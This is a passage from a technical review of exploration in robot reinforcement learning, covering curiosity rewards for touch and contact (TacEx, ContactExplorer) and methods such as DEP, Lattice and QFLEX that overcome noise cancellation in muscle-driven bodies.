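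*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between hand-picked variables and learned features. It rewards a robot hand for touching new parts of an object with each finger, and uses a learned code to keep separate counts for different object positions. The designers chose contact as what to explore, but they used the same choice for seven tasks and five kinds of hand. During training, the method still needs the object's exact shape and position from the simulator, along with its target position.

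## Directing curiosity at touch and contact

Schwarke and colleagues had to choose new variables for each task. Touch is a more general choice because nearly every manipulation task requires the robot to press on something. Two methods from 2026 use touch. TacEx rewards a robot for uncertainty about what it will feel, and ContactExplorer rewards a hand for making new contacts.

### Why robots seldom find contact by chance

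Once a gripper has moved the last centimetre onto a cube, a sideways movement that would have left the cube in place may drag it or tip it over, depending on friction and force. A novelty reward based on distances between states changes very little over that last centimetre.

Contact states are also a tiny fraction of the states a robot can reach. Suppose one fingertip moves around a cubic workspace 50 cm on each side, with a 5 cm cube on the floor. The cube's five exposed faces have a total area of 125 cm². If the fingertip counts as touching when it is within 2 mm of a face, contact takes up about 25 of the workspace's 125,000 cm³, or 1 part in 5,000. A grasp is rarer still, since it needs two fingertips on opposite faces at once. Iten and colleagues, who developed TacEx, argue that robots exploring with random actions therefore spend most of their training moving through empty space.

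Hindsight experience replay, a standard remedy for sparse rewards, doesn't help until the robot makes contact with the object. It relabels a failed trial as if the object's final position had been the goal, so the robot learns from its failures. But Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* that relabelling teaches the robot nothing if it never moved the object.

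### Earlier rewards for touch

In *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration*, Pape, Oddo and colleagues (2012) fitted a robot finger with an array of tiny touch sensors. Its reward depended on how much information the sensor readings held for a learner trying to compress them. Starting from random movements, the finger developed a small set of basic skills.

Vulin and colleagues used a simpler reward. Their simulated arm earned 0.25 per step once the total force it had felt during a trial passed a threshold, and 0.75 per step while the object was at its goal. The threshold was 10 newtons for pushing and lifting, and 3 newtons for sliding a puck, which needs only a brief kick. After the arm passed the threshold, the touch reward continued until the end of the trial, so the arm gained nothing by pressing harder and could turn to the task. It learned much faster than with hindsight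 experience replay alone, especially at pushing and lifting. Adding force readings to the observations without the reward usually made no difference. The researchers had to position the sensors carefully so that the arm could not earn the reward by pushing on the table. The reward never fades with experience, so it encourages the arm to touch things but not to search for new kinds of touch.

In *Haptics-based Curiosity for Sparse-reward Tasks* (2022), Rajeswar and colleagues rewarded surprise instead. Their robot learned to predict touch readings from camera images and earned a reward when a prediction was wrong. After the robot had explored without a task, the program relabelled the stored experience with task rewards and the robot began to practise the task. In simulation, it learned to push objects and open doors from curiosity and a sparse reward, and did better than when it was rewarded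 for surprise about vision or touch alone. But this method also rewards touches that are random, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

### Curiosity about gentle contact

A robot that seeks contact may damage itself or what it touches. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalised sudden increases in force. If the force on a sensor rises by m newtons in one step, the penalty is

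m × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^{2(m − 2)}))

The penalty for a jump from 0 to 5 newtons is almost 5, while the total penalty for five steps of 1 newton is about 0.6. Agents earned a reward of 1 for pressing a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, so the task was worthwhile only if they pressed gradually rather than hitting the block. But agents that received only the task reward and the penalty learned to touch nothing, because they encountered the penalty before they first succeeded.

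The researchers solved this by making the agent curious about the penalty. An ensemble of five networks predicts the size of the penalty, and the agent earns a reward when the actual penalty differs from the prediction. The agent receives this reward only when there is a penalty, so moving through empty space earns nothing. The reward also shrinks for large penalties, which encourages the agent to explore light touches more than hard ones.

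Huang and colleagues tested the method on a five-fingered Shadow Hand with 20 motors, in simulation and on hardware. Of the methods they tried, only this one learned effectively to press both an ordinary block and a "fragile" one, where a force increase of more than 3 newtons ended the trial with a negative reward. Agents rewarded for ordinary surprise about the hand's dynamics explored interesting finger positions but made little contact. Each real-world run lasted 25,000 steps, or about 21 minutes of movement at 20 steps a second. Pressing a block is a very simple task, but the result is rare evidence that curiosity about touch can work on a real hand with many joints.

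### TacEx: uncertainty about what the robot will feel

TacEx rewards the robot when an ensemble of models disagrees about touch. This disagreement should fade as the robot learns, whereas surprise at random readings would persist. The gripper's touch sensors produce a *force map*, a grid in which each cell records pressure and sideways force as a three-dimensional vector. Summing these vectors into a single total would lose where contact occurs and many of the signs that an object is turning or slipping.

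One neural network turns the camera image into a short list of numbers and another does the same for the force map. The robot's state consists of these two lists and a third, the latent state, which is a learned summary of the robot's condition. The bonus is a weighted sum of the ensemble's disagreement about each part:

bonus = ω_vision ‖σ_vision‖ + ω_touch ‖σ_touch‖ + ω_latent ‖σ_latent‖

Each σ lists the disagreements about one part of the state, and the designer chooses each weight ω. This bonus replaces the single measure of disagreement in MaxInfoRL.

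Suppose the models disagree by 0.5 about vision and 0 about touch when the gripper sweeps through an unfamiliar part of its workspace, and by 0.3 about vision and 0.6 about touch when it presses on an object. With a weight on vision alone, the sweep gets a higher reward than the press (0.5 against 0.3). With equal weights on vision and touch, the press gets the higher reward (0.9 against 0.5). With a weight on touch alone, the sweep gets no reward.

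A bonus for touch alone gives the robot little direction before its first contact. Every force reading until then is zero, so the models should all come to predict zero force. The first contact therefore still depends partly on chance. A gripper above a table may touch something soon enough, but a humanoid that has to walk to the table may not.

### Reward-free tests with one and four objects

Iten and colleagues first placed a simulated gripper in a scene with one object and gave it no task reward. They tested random actions and six versions of the disagreement bonus, including versions based on touch alone, vision alone, the latent state alone, and touch with vision. Each version ran with five random seeds. When the bonus included touch, the gripper spent more of its time grasping the object. Without touch, it rarely engaged with the object, even though the bonus still rewarded uncertainty.

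The researchers then tested whether the collected data was useful for a task. They labelled it with a sparse reward for lifting the object to a target and trained a new policy on it without any further practice. They compared this with DrQ, an algorithm that learns from camera images and practised the task directly. The gripper exploring through touch interacted with the object substantially more than DrQ did. On the task itself, Iten and colleagues report only that the touch-driven data may lead to higher pick-and-place scores.

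With three more objects in the scene, touch was again crucial for grasping and for the later task, but the weights affected which objects the gripper handled. The researchers measured this with an effective number of objects, 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits of the gripper's choice of object. The number ranges from 1, when every grasp is of the same object, to 4, when grasps are divided equally among all four. It was close to 1 for touch alone and about 2 for touch with vision. A value of about 2 could mean that the gripper handled just two objects equally often, or that 80% of grasps were of one object and the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

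With touch alone, the gripper concentrated on one object, probably because a force map contains no information about where the gripper is or what else is on the table. The gripper can find new sensations by squeezing the same object at new angles, but it gets no reward while moving to another one. A second object of similar shape may also feel much the same. A camera image shows the second object, and predictions from models that were not trained on its motion should disagree about what will happen when the gripper pushes it. Iten and colleagues credit this visual disagreement with keeping the gripper exploring several objects, though they did not test the mechanism separately. Touch alone did slightly better on the later task, which required lifting only one object.

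### Improving a pretrained robot policy

Iten and colleagues also used TacEx to improve a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model, π₀, had learned from demonstrations without touch data. It produces an action by refining random noise, so different noise leads to different actions. They left π₀ unchanged and trained a small network to choose the noise, a technique called diffusion steering. This presumably limits exploration to behaviour that π₀ can already produce, but those actions are much more sensible than random joint commands.

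The small network received force maps of 32 by 64 cells, or 6,144 numbers, which were not given to π₀. Its reward was a sparse task reward plus the TacEx bonus. It was tested on eight simulated household tasks, such as putting ketchup in a tray or a book in a caddy, with ten seeds each. Versions whose bonus included disagreement about touch usually performed best. On tasks where π₀ already explored enough, the bonus mattered less and sometimes distracted the robot.

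Another experiment on the ketchup task separated the benefits of sensing touch from those of being curious about it. Touch readings helped even without a curiosity bonus. But when the network received touch readings, it did worse with a bonus that covered only the other senses than with one that included touch. Touch with vision had the highest average final success rate on each of five tasks. Touch alone had been slightly better for lifting a single object, so the best weights depend on the purpose.

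### ContactExplorer: counting which finger touches which surface

A hand with several fingers can hold an object in many ways, but a reward for contact in general does not encourage it to try more than one. Liu and colleagues' ContactExplorer therefore keeps a count for every combination of object state, finger and surface region. In most tasks, it divides the object's surface into 32 regions. A learned code sorts the object's current and target positions into 32 states, so a hand with four fingers has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 counts.

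If a finger has touched a region n times before, touching it again has a novelty weight of

w(n) = (n + 1)^(−1/2)

The weight for each finger's contact again follows the visit-count rule, so it is 1 at the first contact, 0.5 after 3 contacts and 0.1 after 99. The hand's score S is the sum of the weights for all the fingers in contact, divided by the total number of fingers. The reward is proportional to how far S exceeds its previous best in the same trial. For example, when one finger of four touches a new region, S is 0.25. Keeping the finger there earns nothing more, because the count rises and the weight falls. If a second finger touches a new region when the first finger's count has reached 3, S becomes (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375, and the hand earns a reward for the extra 0.125.

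Counts alone would leave the same gap before first contact as in TacEx. ContactExplorer fills it with a reward for approaching regions that a finger has seldom touched. Each finger f has a score

Φ_f = Σ_m w(n_m) exp(−d_m / σ)

where d_m is the distance from the finger to the m-th point on the object's surface, n_m is that finger's count for the region containing the point, and σ is 3 cm. A point in an untouched region 3 cm away adds 0.37 to the score. A point in a region with 99 previous contacts can add at most 0.1, even when the finger is touching it. Again the hand earns a reward only for beating its best score in the trial. A reward for first contact can also encourage a robot to explore its own body, as in *Baby Sophia* (2025).

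### Seven tasks, five hands and a real robot

Liu and colleagues tested ContactExplorer in simulation on seven tasks, mainly with a robot arm and a LEAP Hand with 16 degrees of freedom. The comparison included the task reward alone and the task reward plus one of three other exploration rewards: visit counts for learned state codes, the haptic prediction error from Rajeswar and colleagues, and Random Network Distillation (RND) on the distance between hand and object. The table gives success rates at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

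| Task | Task reward only | State counts | Haptic error | RND on distance | ContactExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull one object from a packed row | 77 | 77 | 68 | 91 | 96 |
| Retrieve a cube from a narrow container | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Turn an object in the hand | 78 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| Open an object with two hands | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 96 |
| Lift a board with two hands | 36 | 16 | 38 | 18 | 80 |
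| Grasp and carry an object | 68 | 72 | 61 | 44 | 79 |
| Lift a cube from a tightly filled bin | 53 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 77 |
| Average | 58 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 86 |

ContactExplorer also learned faster. It averaged 75% when it was 40% of the way through training, while no other method exceeded 47% at that point. Its advantage was largest where an ordinary grasp is impossible. In the narrow container, the gaps beside the cube are too small for a finger, so the hand has to use contact with the inside walls. On the turning and two-handed opening tasks, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between seeds.

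Every method in these tests received a task reward, so the results do not show what ContactExplorer could learn without one. For most tasks, the reward included terms for bringing the hand closer to the object and for moving the object towards its goal while certain contacts held. For the narrow container, the designers also specified which wall the cube could touch. The results do show that contact novelty can add a great deal to a fairly informative task reward. The gripper in Iten and colleagues' exploration tests, by contrast, had no task reward.

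In the container task, the hand succeeded 88% of the time with the contact and approach rewards together, but only 36% of the time with either one alone. When it started near the cube and received only the task reward, it succeeded 33% of the time. Halving both the contact and approach rewards reduced success to 52% and quadrupling them reduced it to 56%, while doubling them made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues tested the separate counts for different object states using a box that started in one of two positions and needed to be pushed in opposite directions. The hand always succeeded with separate counts, but only 18% of the time with one shared count, because contacts made in one position no longer counted as new in the other.

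The researchers trained separate policies for five hands on turning and grasping. ContactExplorer improved the average result for every hand. It roughly doubled the number of consecutive successful turns for most hands, but most could already grasp well without it.

For the real-world test, the researchers recorded 1,000 successful simulated trials of pulling an object from a packed row and trained a second policy to imitate them. This policy received only joint positions and a 3D scan from two depth cameras, so the real hand needed neither touch readings nor the object's exact position. In 30 trials, it freed the target object 23 times and carried it to the goal 10 times. A policy that had learned from the task reward alone freed the object 11 times and carried it to the goal once. The better policy still failed in two thirds of its trials, often because the hand didn't catch and steady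 the object after freeing it.

### Whether force signals are too discontinuous

Liu and colleagues argue that forces, which TacEx depends on, are too noisy and discontinuous to guide exploration with a multi-fingered hand. ContactExplorer uses force only as part of a yes-or-no test for contact. A finger counts as touching if it is within half a centimetre of the object and the measured force exceeds 0.01 newtons.

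Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how a robot hand moves objects. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, they explain that forces spike and speeds jump at the moment of touch. Real sensors also depend on calibration, and their readings fluctuate even when the contact stays the same. Jing and colleagues therefore gave the model a single signal for whether any fingertip is touching the object. These problems are a good reason to avoid exact forces when predicting motion, but the researchers did not test exploration.

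Liu and colleagues have some evidence about exploration. After 40% of training, the bonus for haptic prediction error had the lowest average success rate, 34%, compared with 47% for the task reward alone. They attribute this to unreliable force predictions. By the end of training, it had caught up with state counts and slightly overtaken RND on distance, two bonuses that don't rely on predicting force. None of the three bonuses beat the task reward on average, so unreliable force predictions can't be the whole explanation.

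This result also doesn't settle whether TacEx would fail, because disagreement between models responds differently to spikes. If timing too fine for the robot to sense decides whether a command produces 2 newtons or 10, well-trained models should all predict the average, as with the coin tosses, and stop disagreeing. Real networks may keep disagreeing about exactly where the force jumps from zero at the object's surface, because a smooth function has difficulty fitting such a jump.

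Huang and colleagues' experiment is evidence that force can guide a multi-fingered hand, since their curiosity reward came from force-based penalties and worked on real hardware. Liu and colleagues object that a single measure of gentleness for the whole hand is too coarse to encourage varied contacts. Iten and colleagues' results support this point. In the five-task comparison, touch with vision beat versions that used only the total touch signal, whether the reward was for the total itself or for disagreement about it.

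How a model learns from contact can matter as much as the sensor. In *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation*, Gordon, Baraki and colleagues had a two-fingered robot find the shape and position of an unknown object by touch, choosing movements by how much information it expected to gain. Learning through a simulation of rigid collisions can fail because the prediction often stays the same as the estimated shape changes slightly, then suddenly jumps. Gordon and colleagues avoided this by letting the estimate break the laws of physics slightly and penalising the violations. Their robot needed less than 10 seconds of data after first contact, and learned significantly faster when it sought information than when it moved at random. But it used only the presence and direction of contact, not the amount of force, so the experiment doesn't show that force readings are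 reliable.

Neither Iten and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their method with the other's, and their experiments differ in the number of fingers, the task reward and the access to object positions. TacEx has run only on a simulated two-fingered gripper, without sensor noise, calibration drift or wear. A fair test would use disagreement over force maps on Liu and colleagues' hands, with realistic sensor noise.

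### What each method assumes

All these methods assume that contact is worth exploring, but they require different information from the designer.

| Method | What earns the intrinsic reward | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vulin and colleagues | Enough total force in a trial | A force threshold, careful sensor placement and the object's position |
| Huang and colleagues | Surprise about the impact penalty | Limits on acceptable impact |
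| TacEx | Disagreement about touch, with other senses optional | Force-map sensors and a weight for each sense |
| ContactExplorer | New pairs of finger and surface region, and approaches to them | The object's shape, its current and target positions, and reward sizes |

ContactExplorer's requirements are easy to meet in simulation but hard to meet with an unfamiliar object in a kitchen. The method also suits some tasks poorly, such as pressing a soap pump several times. Each press requires the same contact and the pump returns to the same state, so the reward fades while the robot still needs the behaviour.

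TacEx needs no model of the object, which makes practice on a real robot more plausible. But its bonus doesn't limit force or keep the gripper away from things it shouldn't touch. Iten and colleagues suggest adding explicit safety constraints and starting from previously collected data, but have not tested either with TacEx.

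## Why random movement fails with many actuators and what replaces it

TacEx cannot reward a gripper for touching an object until the two have come into contact. Every intrinsic reward has a similar limitation, because a learning algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that the robot has tried. An agent with a forward model can also score actions it has only simulated, but it still needs a way to generate them. How a robot generates its actions therefore matters separately from how it rewards them.

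Most algorithms explore by adding a separate random number, called exploration noise, to each actuator's command at every step. This usually produces enough variety on a body with a few motors. On an overactuated body, which has more actuators than degrees of freedom, the random numbers largely cancel out. The body hardly moves, so there is little new experience for even a well-designed curiosity reward to reinforce. Muscles make a body overactuated, so most of the evidence comes from simulated people and animals.

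### How independent noise cancels at a joint

Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, explain the cancellation with a single joint. Suppose n actuators share the work of the joint, so each supplies at most 1/n of the full torque. If one actuator doing all the work would produce a random torque with variance σ², then the variance of the shared torque is

Var = σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ]

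where ρ is the average correlation between the torques of two actuators. The first term comes from the variation of each actuator by itself, and the second from all the pairs. With independent noise ρ is 0, so only the first term remains, and it shrinks as actuators are added. The table gives the standard deviation of the joint's torque as a share of what a single actuator would produce.

| Actuators sharing the joint | Independent noise (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated noise (ρ = 0.1) |
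|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 74% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 50 | 14% | 34% |
| 300 | 6% | 32% |

A small correlation in the noise makes a large difference when there are many actuators. As actuators are added, the torque shrinks towards zero if the noise is independent, but never falls below 32% if the correlation is 0.1.

Stronger noise can't make up for the loss, because every actuator has a maximum force. If commands range from −1 to 1, σ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when each actuator switches at random between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Even then, 300 independent actuators vary the joint's torque by only 6% of its maximum.

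### Opposing muscles and slow muscles

A muscle can pull but not push, so each joint needs muscles on opposite sides. In *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Chiappa, Huang and colleagues (2023) consider an elbow with one muscle that bends it and one that straightens it. The elbow's acceleration is α(a_e − a_f), where a_e and a_f are the activations of the straightening and bending muscles and α is a constant. If both activations receive independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the acceleration is 2α²σ². If the noise instead raises one activation by as much as it lowers the other, the variance doubles to 4α²σ². If both muscles receive the same noise, the variance is zero and the elbow only stiffens.

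The correlation between torques therefore matters, not the correlation between commands. Sending the same random number to every muscle would mostly make the body rigid. Noise has to raise some commands while lowering others, in a pattern that suits the skeleton, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get that pattern.

Muscles also respond slowly. In the simulator MuJoCo, a muscle's activation z follows the command u with a lag:

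dz/dt = (u − z) / τ

At half activation, τ is 12.5 milliseconds when the command is higher than the activation and 32 milliseconds when it is lower. If the command changes at random every 10 milliseconds, the muscle averages several commands, which removes more of the variation.

Rewarding a policy for acting more randomly is a common way to increase exploration, but it can fail with muscles. *Exciting Action* (Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated humanoid with 92 muscles and 16 degrees of freedom. The policy drew each muscle command from a bell curve, and the simulator clipped it to between 0 and 1. In preliminary runs with a bonus for randomness, the policy moved the centre of the curve far outside that range. The commands still varied widely before clipping, but afterwards the muscles were almost always fully on or fully off.

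### Bodies with one motor per joint

Wei, Zuo and Sui (2026) argue in *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* that the effect of noise also shrinks on bodies without redundant actuators. They consider a flat chain with N joints and a fixed total length L, so each link has length L/N. If every angle varies independently with variance σ², they find that the tip's position has a variance of about σ²L²/N. With 100 joints, the standard deviation of the tip's position would be a tenth of that for a single rigid link of the same total length.

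However, in their proof, each angle moves only its own link. In most robot arms, turning the shoulder also moves the elbow and the hand. For small random turns of a straight arm, the variance at the hand therefore grows with the number of joints, roughly as σ²L²N/3. It would start to shrink only with enough joints for the random bends to crumple the arm. An arm with seven joints that each turn by a few degrees is far from that point.

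So the result doesn't show that independent noise leaves a humanoid's hand motionless. In a robot like the H1, which has one motor for each joint it can drive, the noise moves the limbs, but seldom together in a useful way, as in the toy calculation with the door.

### Differential extrinsic plasticity

Schumacher and colleagues replace noise with a small controller called differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which Der and Martius introduced in 2015. DEP identifies which muscles work together from how the body moves. It computes no reward and has no goal, so it is a way of generating movement rather than a form of intrinsic motivation.

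The controller needs one sensor reading per actuator. For a muscle, this is its length plus a scaled measure of its force. It turns the list of readings s into commands a:

a_t = tanh(κ C s_t + h_t)

The matrix C determines how strongly each reading affects each muscle, and starts at zero. The constant κ amplifies the result, the tanh function keeps the commands within limits, and h is a bias.

At every step the controller updates C according to how fast the readings are changing now (ṡ_t) and how fast they were changing a moment earlier (ṡ_{t−Δt}):

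τ dC/dt = −ṡ_t ṡ_{t−Δt}ᵀ − C

The product on the right compares every muscle's current change with every muscle's earlier change and strengthens the connections between muscles that vary together. The product has a minus sign because a muscle shortens when excited. The final −C makes old connections fade at a rate set by τ.

Two further rules keep the body moving. The controller rescales C at every step so that its commands stay strong wherever the body is. The bias h drifts in the opposite direction to recent commands, so the controller can't hold a joint against its limit for long.

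Suppose an elbow is more than half bent and still bending. The bending muscle has been shortening and the straightening muscle lengthening, both now and a moment ago. The update produces a C that excites the bending muscle and relaxes the other, so the movement gets stronger. When the elbow reaches its limit and rebounds, the current change has the opposite sign to the earlier one. C reverses and the controller straightens the elbow, so an accidental movement becomes a swing.

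In a whole body, a swinging leg also stretches muscles at the hip and in the other leg, and the same rule connects those muscles. The designer only has to specify which sensor belongs to which muscle and that exciting a muscle shortens it, not how the skeleton is built.

To combine DEP with learning, Schumacher and colleagues first let DEP control the body alone, and they store the resulting experience. After that, DEP alternates with the learned policy within each trial. In the arm tasks, DEP has a 1% chance of taking over after each of the policy's actions and keeps control for 20 steps, or a fifth of a second, so it is in control about a sixth of the time. They also tried adding DEP's commands to the policy's, as one would with noise, but this produced chaotic behaviour and hindered learning.

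### Tests with up to 600 commands and 120 muscles

Schumacher and colleagues first measured how much of its workspace a simulated two-joint arm covered when it had no task. They replaced its 2 torque commands with as many as 600, averaging up to 300 commands to set the torque at each joint. This added redundant commands without changing the arm. When the commands were independent noise, the arm covered less of its workspace as the number of commands grew. The same happened with three kinds of noise that vary more slowly. With DEP, the hand covered its whole reachable area regardless of the number of commands.

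When six muscles moved the arm instead, most kinds of noise did even worse, while DEP again reached full coverage. The tuning favoured the noise, because the researchers tuned each kind separately for each arm and number of commands but tuned DEP only once, on a different arm.

They then added DEP to MPO, a standard learning algorithm. The table also includes results with hindsight relabelling of failed attempts. Scores are averages over all of training. The reaching scores are success rates, and the others are returns, which can't be compared between tasks.

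| Task | Muscles | MPO | MPO with DEP | MPO with relabelling | MPO with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with a two-joint arm ("arm26") | 6 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Reach with a human arm | 50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Reach with an ostrich's neck | 52 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Hop on human legs ("human-hop") | 18 | 0 | 472 | – | – |
| Run on human legs | 18 | 1,395 | 1,601 | – | – |
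| Run as an ostrich | 120 | 4,064 | 4,432 | – | – |

Hopping is the best test of whether DEP can produce a first success. The simulated human earned a reward only while its centre of mass was more than 1.08 metres up, and with MPO alone it never earned any. DEP produced movements violent or varied enough to cross that threshold, so learning could begin. In one run with DEP, the simulated human earned the reward by lifting a leg above its shoulders instead of hopping.

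DEP's advantage is less clear in reaching tasks. With the ostrich's neck, relabelling alone did almost as well as relabelling with DEP, so making better use of failures can sometimes replace better movement. But relabelling needs a goal that can be swapped for another, and hopping doesn't have one. It also needs the body to move. When 600 commands controlled the six-muscle arm, relabelling raised MPO's success only slightly, while DEP still solved the task quickly.

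The two running tasks reward speed at every step, so noise alone can produce some reward, and DEP's advantage was modest. But the simulated human ended up alternating its legs properly in all five training runs with DEP, compared with one of five without it. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that the movements still differ from those of real people.

### Noise that persists over time

An older remedy makes the noise change slowly. If an actuator receives 20 independent random pushes in a row, their average is only 22% as large as a typical push, whereas repeating the same push for all 20 steps keeps the average at full size. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise drifts gradually, pink noise contains more slow variation than fast, and a method called gSDE draws a random pattern and keeps it for several steps.

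Slowly changing noise suits sluggish muscles, but it does not stop actuators from cancelling each other. With 300 actuators on a joint, the torque at any moment still varies only 6% as much as it would with one. This explains why the slower kinds of noise also lost coverage in Schumacher and colleagues' test.

### Noise inside the policy

Lattice, the method of Chiappa and colleagues, correlates noise over time and also across actuators. The last layer of a policy network usually holds a list of numbers x, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the commands. Lattice adds noise to x as well as to the commands themselves. The covariance of the commands is then

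W Σ_x Wᵀ + Σ_a

where Σ_x is the variance of the noise in x and Σ_a is that of the noise added directly. Any two muscles that the policy has learned to use together now vary together. In the elbow example, x could be a single number for how far the arm is from its target. Noise in that number raises one muscle's command and lowers the other's, which gives the doubled variance. Chiappa and colleagues confirmed the effect on a more realistic elbow with six muscles, where this noise varied the joint angle more than independent noise of the same size.

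On a simulated humanoid with one motor per joint, Lattice earned 18% more reward than independent noise. On four smaller bodies, it did about as well as pink noise and gSDE. It also helped a simulated hand with 39 muscles to reach and to handle objects, and the resulting policies used 20–60% less energy than those trained with independent noise. It didn't help when each joint of the hand had to reach its own randomly chosen angle, a task that doesn't reward using joints together.

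Lattice takes its pattern from W, which contains arbitrary numbers when training starts. It can therefore amplify coordination that the policy has begun to learn, but before then the pattern contains no information about the body. DEP's pattern reflects the body within seconds because DEP derives it from the movement itself.

### Reflexes and muscle synergies

Instead of changing the noise, a designer can change what the policy commands. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, use a simple model of the stretch reflex. The policy gives each muscle a threshold length λ, and the reflex works out the excitation e from the muscle's length ℓ and its speed of lengthening v:

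e = 50(ℓ − λ) + 0.1 max(v, 0), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Lengths are relative to the muscle's optimal length. With a threshold of 1.00, a motionless muscle is half excited when stretched to 1.01 and fully excited at 1.02. The policy changes its thresholds only when a foot lands or leaves the ground, and about halfway between two such events. Between changes, the reflex excites whichever muscles the movement stretches, so muscles that do the same job act together even if their thresholds vary independently.

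Lee and colleagues trained a simulated body with 90 muscles to sprint, with a reward for forward speed that dropped if the body swayed sideways. The body reached 4.7 metres per second. DEP-RL, the best existing method, produced a lopsided fast walk at about 2.6 metres per second. A policy that commanded muscles directly, with gSDE noise, took a step or two and dived to the ground. Part of the benefit came from holding commands longer, since direct muscle commands held for the same intervals earned about ten times the return of ordinary ones. The reflex increased the return at least another tenfold.

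The researchers also counted how many combinations of joint speeds each method visited during training. The reflex controller visited about two and a half times as many as DEP-RL and about seven times as many as the policies that commanded muscles directly with gSDE noise, whether or not those policies held their commands. These counts reflect what each policy had learned as well as how it explored, since a body that keeps falling after two steps has little chance to try anything else. The reflex controller relies on footsteps for its timing, and Lee and colleagues leave open how it should work for other movements.

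A controller built on muscle synergies, which are groups of muscles that act together in fixed proportions, moved the body in fewer ways than any other method. Geiß and colleagues cite a study in which four synergies accounted for at least 85% of the variation in muscle activity, which suggests that a policy could control a few groups instead of dozens of muscles. Lee and colleagues extracted their synergies from the best sprints of their own reflex controller, so the groups suited the task, but the range of movement was still limited because the synergy controller could only combine the patterns it had been given.

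The restriction can be useful when the aim is to imitate people. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026), a synergy controller kept the activity of all eight leg muscles examined within the range of human variation during walking, while a controller of independent muscles did not.

According to *Diff-Muscle* (2026), a method called DynSyn derives the groups from random perturbations of the body instead of from recordings. DynSyn is also less rigid than a fixed set of synergies. According to *MSK-Bench* (2026), it lets the policy adjust individual muscles within each group, and a schedule changes the limits on these adjustments during early training.

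### Following the gradient of a value function

Wei, Zuo and Sui object that methods based on synergies lose the flexibility that makes a redundant body useful. Their method, QFLEX, keeps a separate command for every muscle and uses the value function to decide how to change those commands. The value function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

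1. An ordinary policy proposes a random action from a bell curve.
2. The program calculates the gradient of Q with respect to the action, which shows how a small change in each command would affect the expected return.
3. It moves all the commands a short way along the gradient, and repeats this 20 times. A cap on the size of each move stops the action from jumping far outside the permitted range.
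4. A second network learns to carry the original proposals to the improved actions, and the agent uses this network when it acts.

Suppose the value function Q rises with the torque at a joint that 300 actuators share. The gradient then has the same sign for all of them, so they shift in the same direction and their contributions add up. Wei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, shifting actions this way never lowers the expected value of Q. Whether the action is really better depends on whether Q is accurate.

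They tested QFLEX on six tasks, including a jumping humanoid, a hand twirling a pen and the ostrich with 120 muscles. QFLEX learned faster than the alternatives, including Lattice, DynSyn and DEP-RL, and its lead was larger on bodies with more actuators. DEP-RL ran with a different learning algorithm from the one Schumacher and colleagues had used, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The improved actions beat the original proposals more often on muscle-driven bodies than on motor-driven ones, as one would expect from the cancellation argument.

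The largest test used a simulated human with 206 joints and 700 muscles. QFLEX learned to walk far better than existing methods for muscle-driven bodies, and a version that used Gaussian noise instead of the gradient steps did significantly worse. QFLEX also learned to run and to perform a ballet routine with spins on one foot. On a smaller model of the legs, muscles with the same function, such as the three parts of the gluteus maximus, varied together although nobody had grouped them.

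These policies learned walking and ballet from rewards that measured how closely the body followed recorded human motion, so almost every action made the score a little better or worse. Under a sparse reward, Q should be zero for every action until the first success, so its gradient would also be zero, apart from the effect of errors in the network. QFLEX can make good use of a reward signal on a body with hundreds of actuators, but that signal has to come from elsewhere.

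*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, also relies on recorded motion. It combined the gradient method with much faster simulation and taught a body with about 700 muscles to reproduce walking, dancing, cartwheels and backflips. Its joint angles were within 2 degrees of the recording on average for walking, and within 7 degrees across the most demanding movements. One running sequence took seven hours to learn on a single consumer graphics card.

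With the same simulator and rewards, the gradient method learned faster and more accurately than PPO, a standard algorithm that uses bell-curve noise, and its advantage was larger for running than for walking. The comparison covered two movements with three training runs each. The same walk could be produced with several patterns of muscle use. When the reward covered only the motion, the correlation between simulated muscle activity and activity measured in people averaged 0.48. Controlling every muscle separately evidently doesn't lead to human muscle patterns unless something else favours them.

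### Combining better movement with intrinsic rewards

Most of these experiments used a task reward, so they don't show how the methods would work with curiosity. Wei, Zuo and Sui compared QFLEX with MaxInfoRL, which adds a bonus for information gain. QFLEX did significantly better on a task where the H1 robot balances on an unstable platform. They argue that an intrinsic reward changes what the robot is looking for but doesn't make it better at searching a large space of actions. The two methods could be combined, but the researchers did not test this.

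In *Explore to Learn*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues come closer to combining these approaches. Their agent first explores with a bonus of the same form as METRA's reward, which rewards it for moving in a chosen direction through a learned representation of states. A second network then compresses all the muscle commands from this phase into a few synergies, and the agent learns its task by controlling those. The program keeps adjusting how the synergies translate into muscle commands, so the synergies aren't completely fixed.

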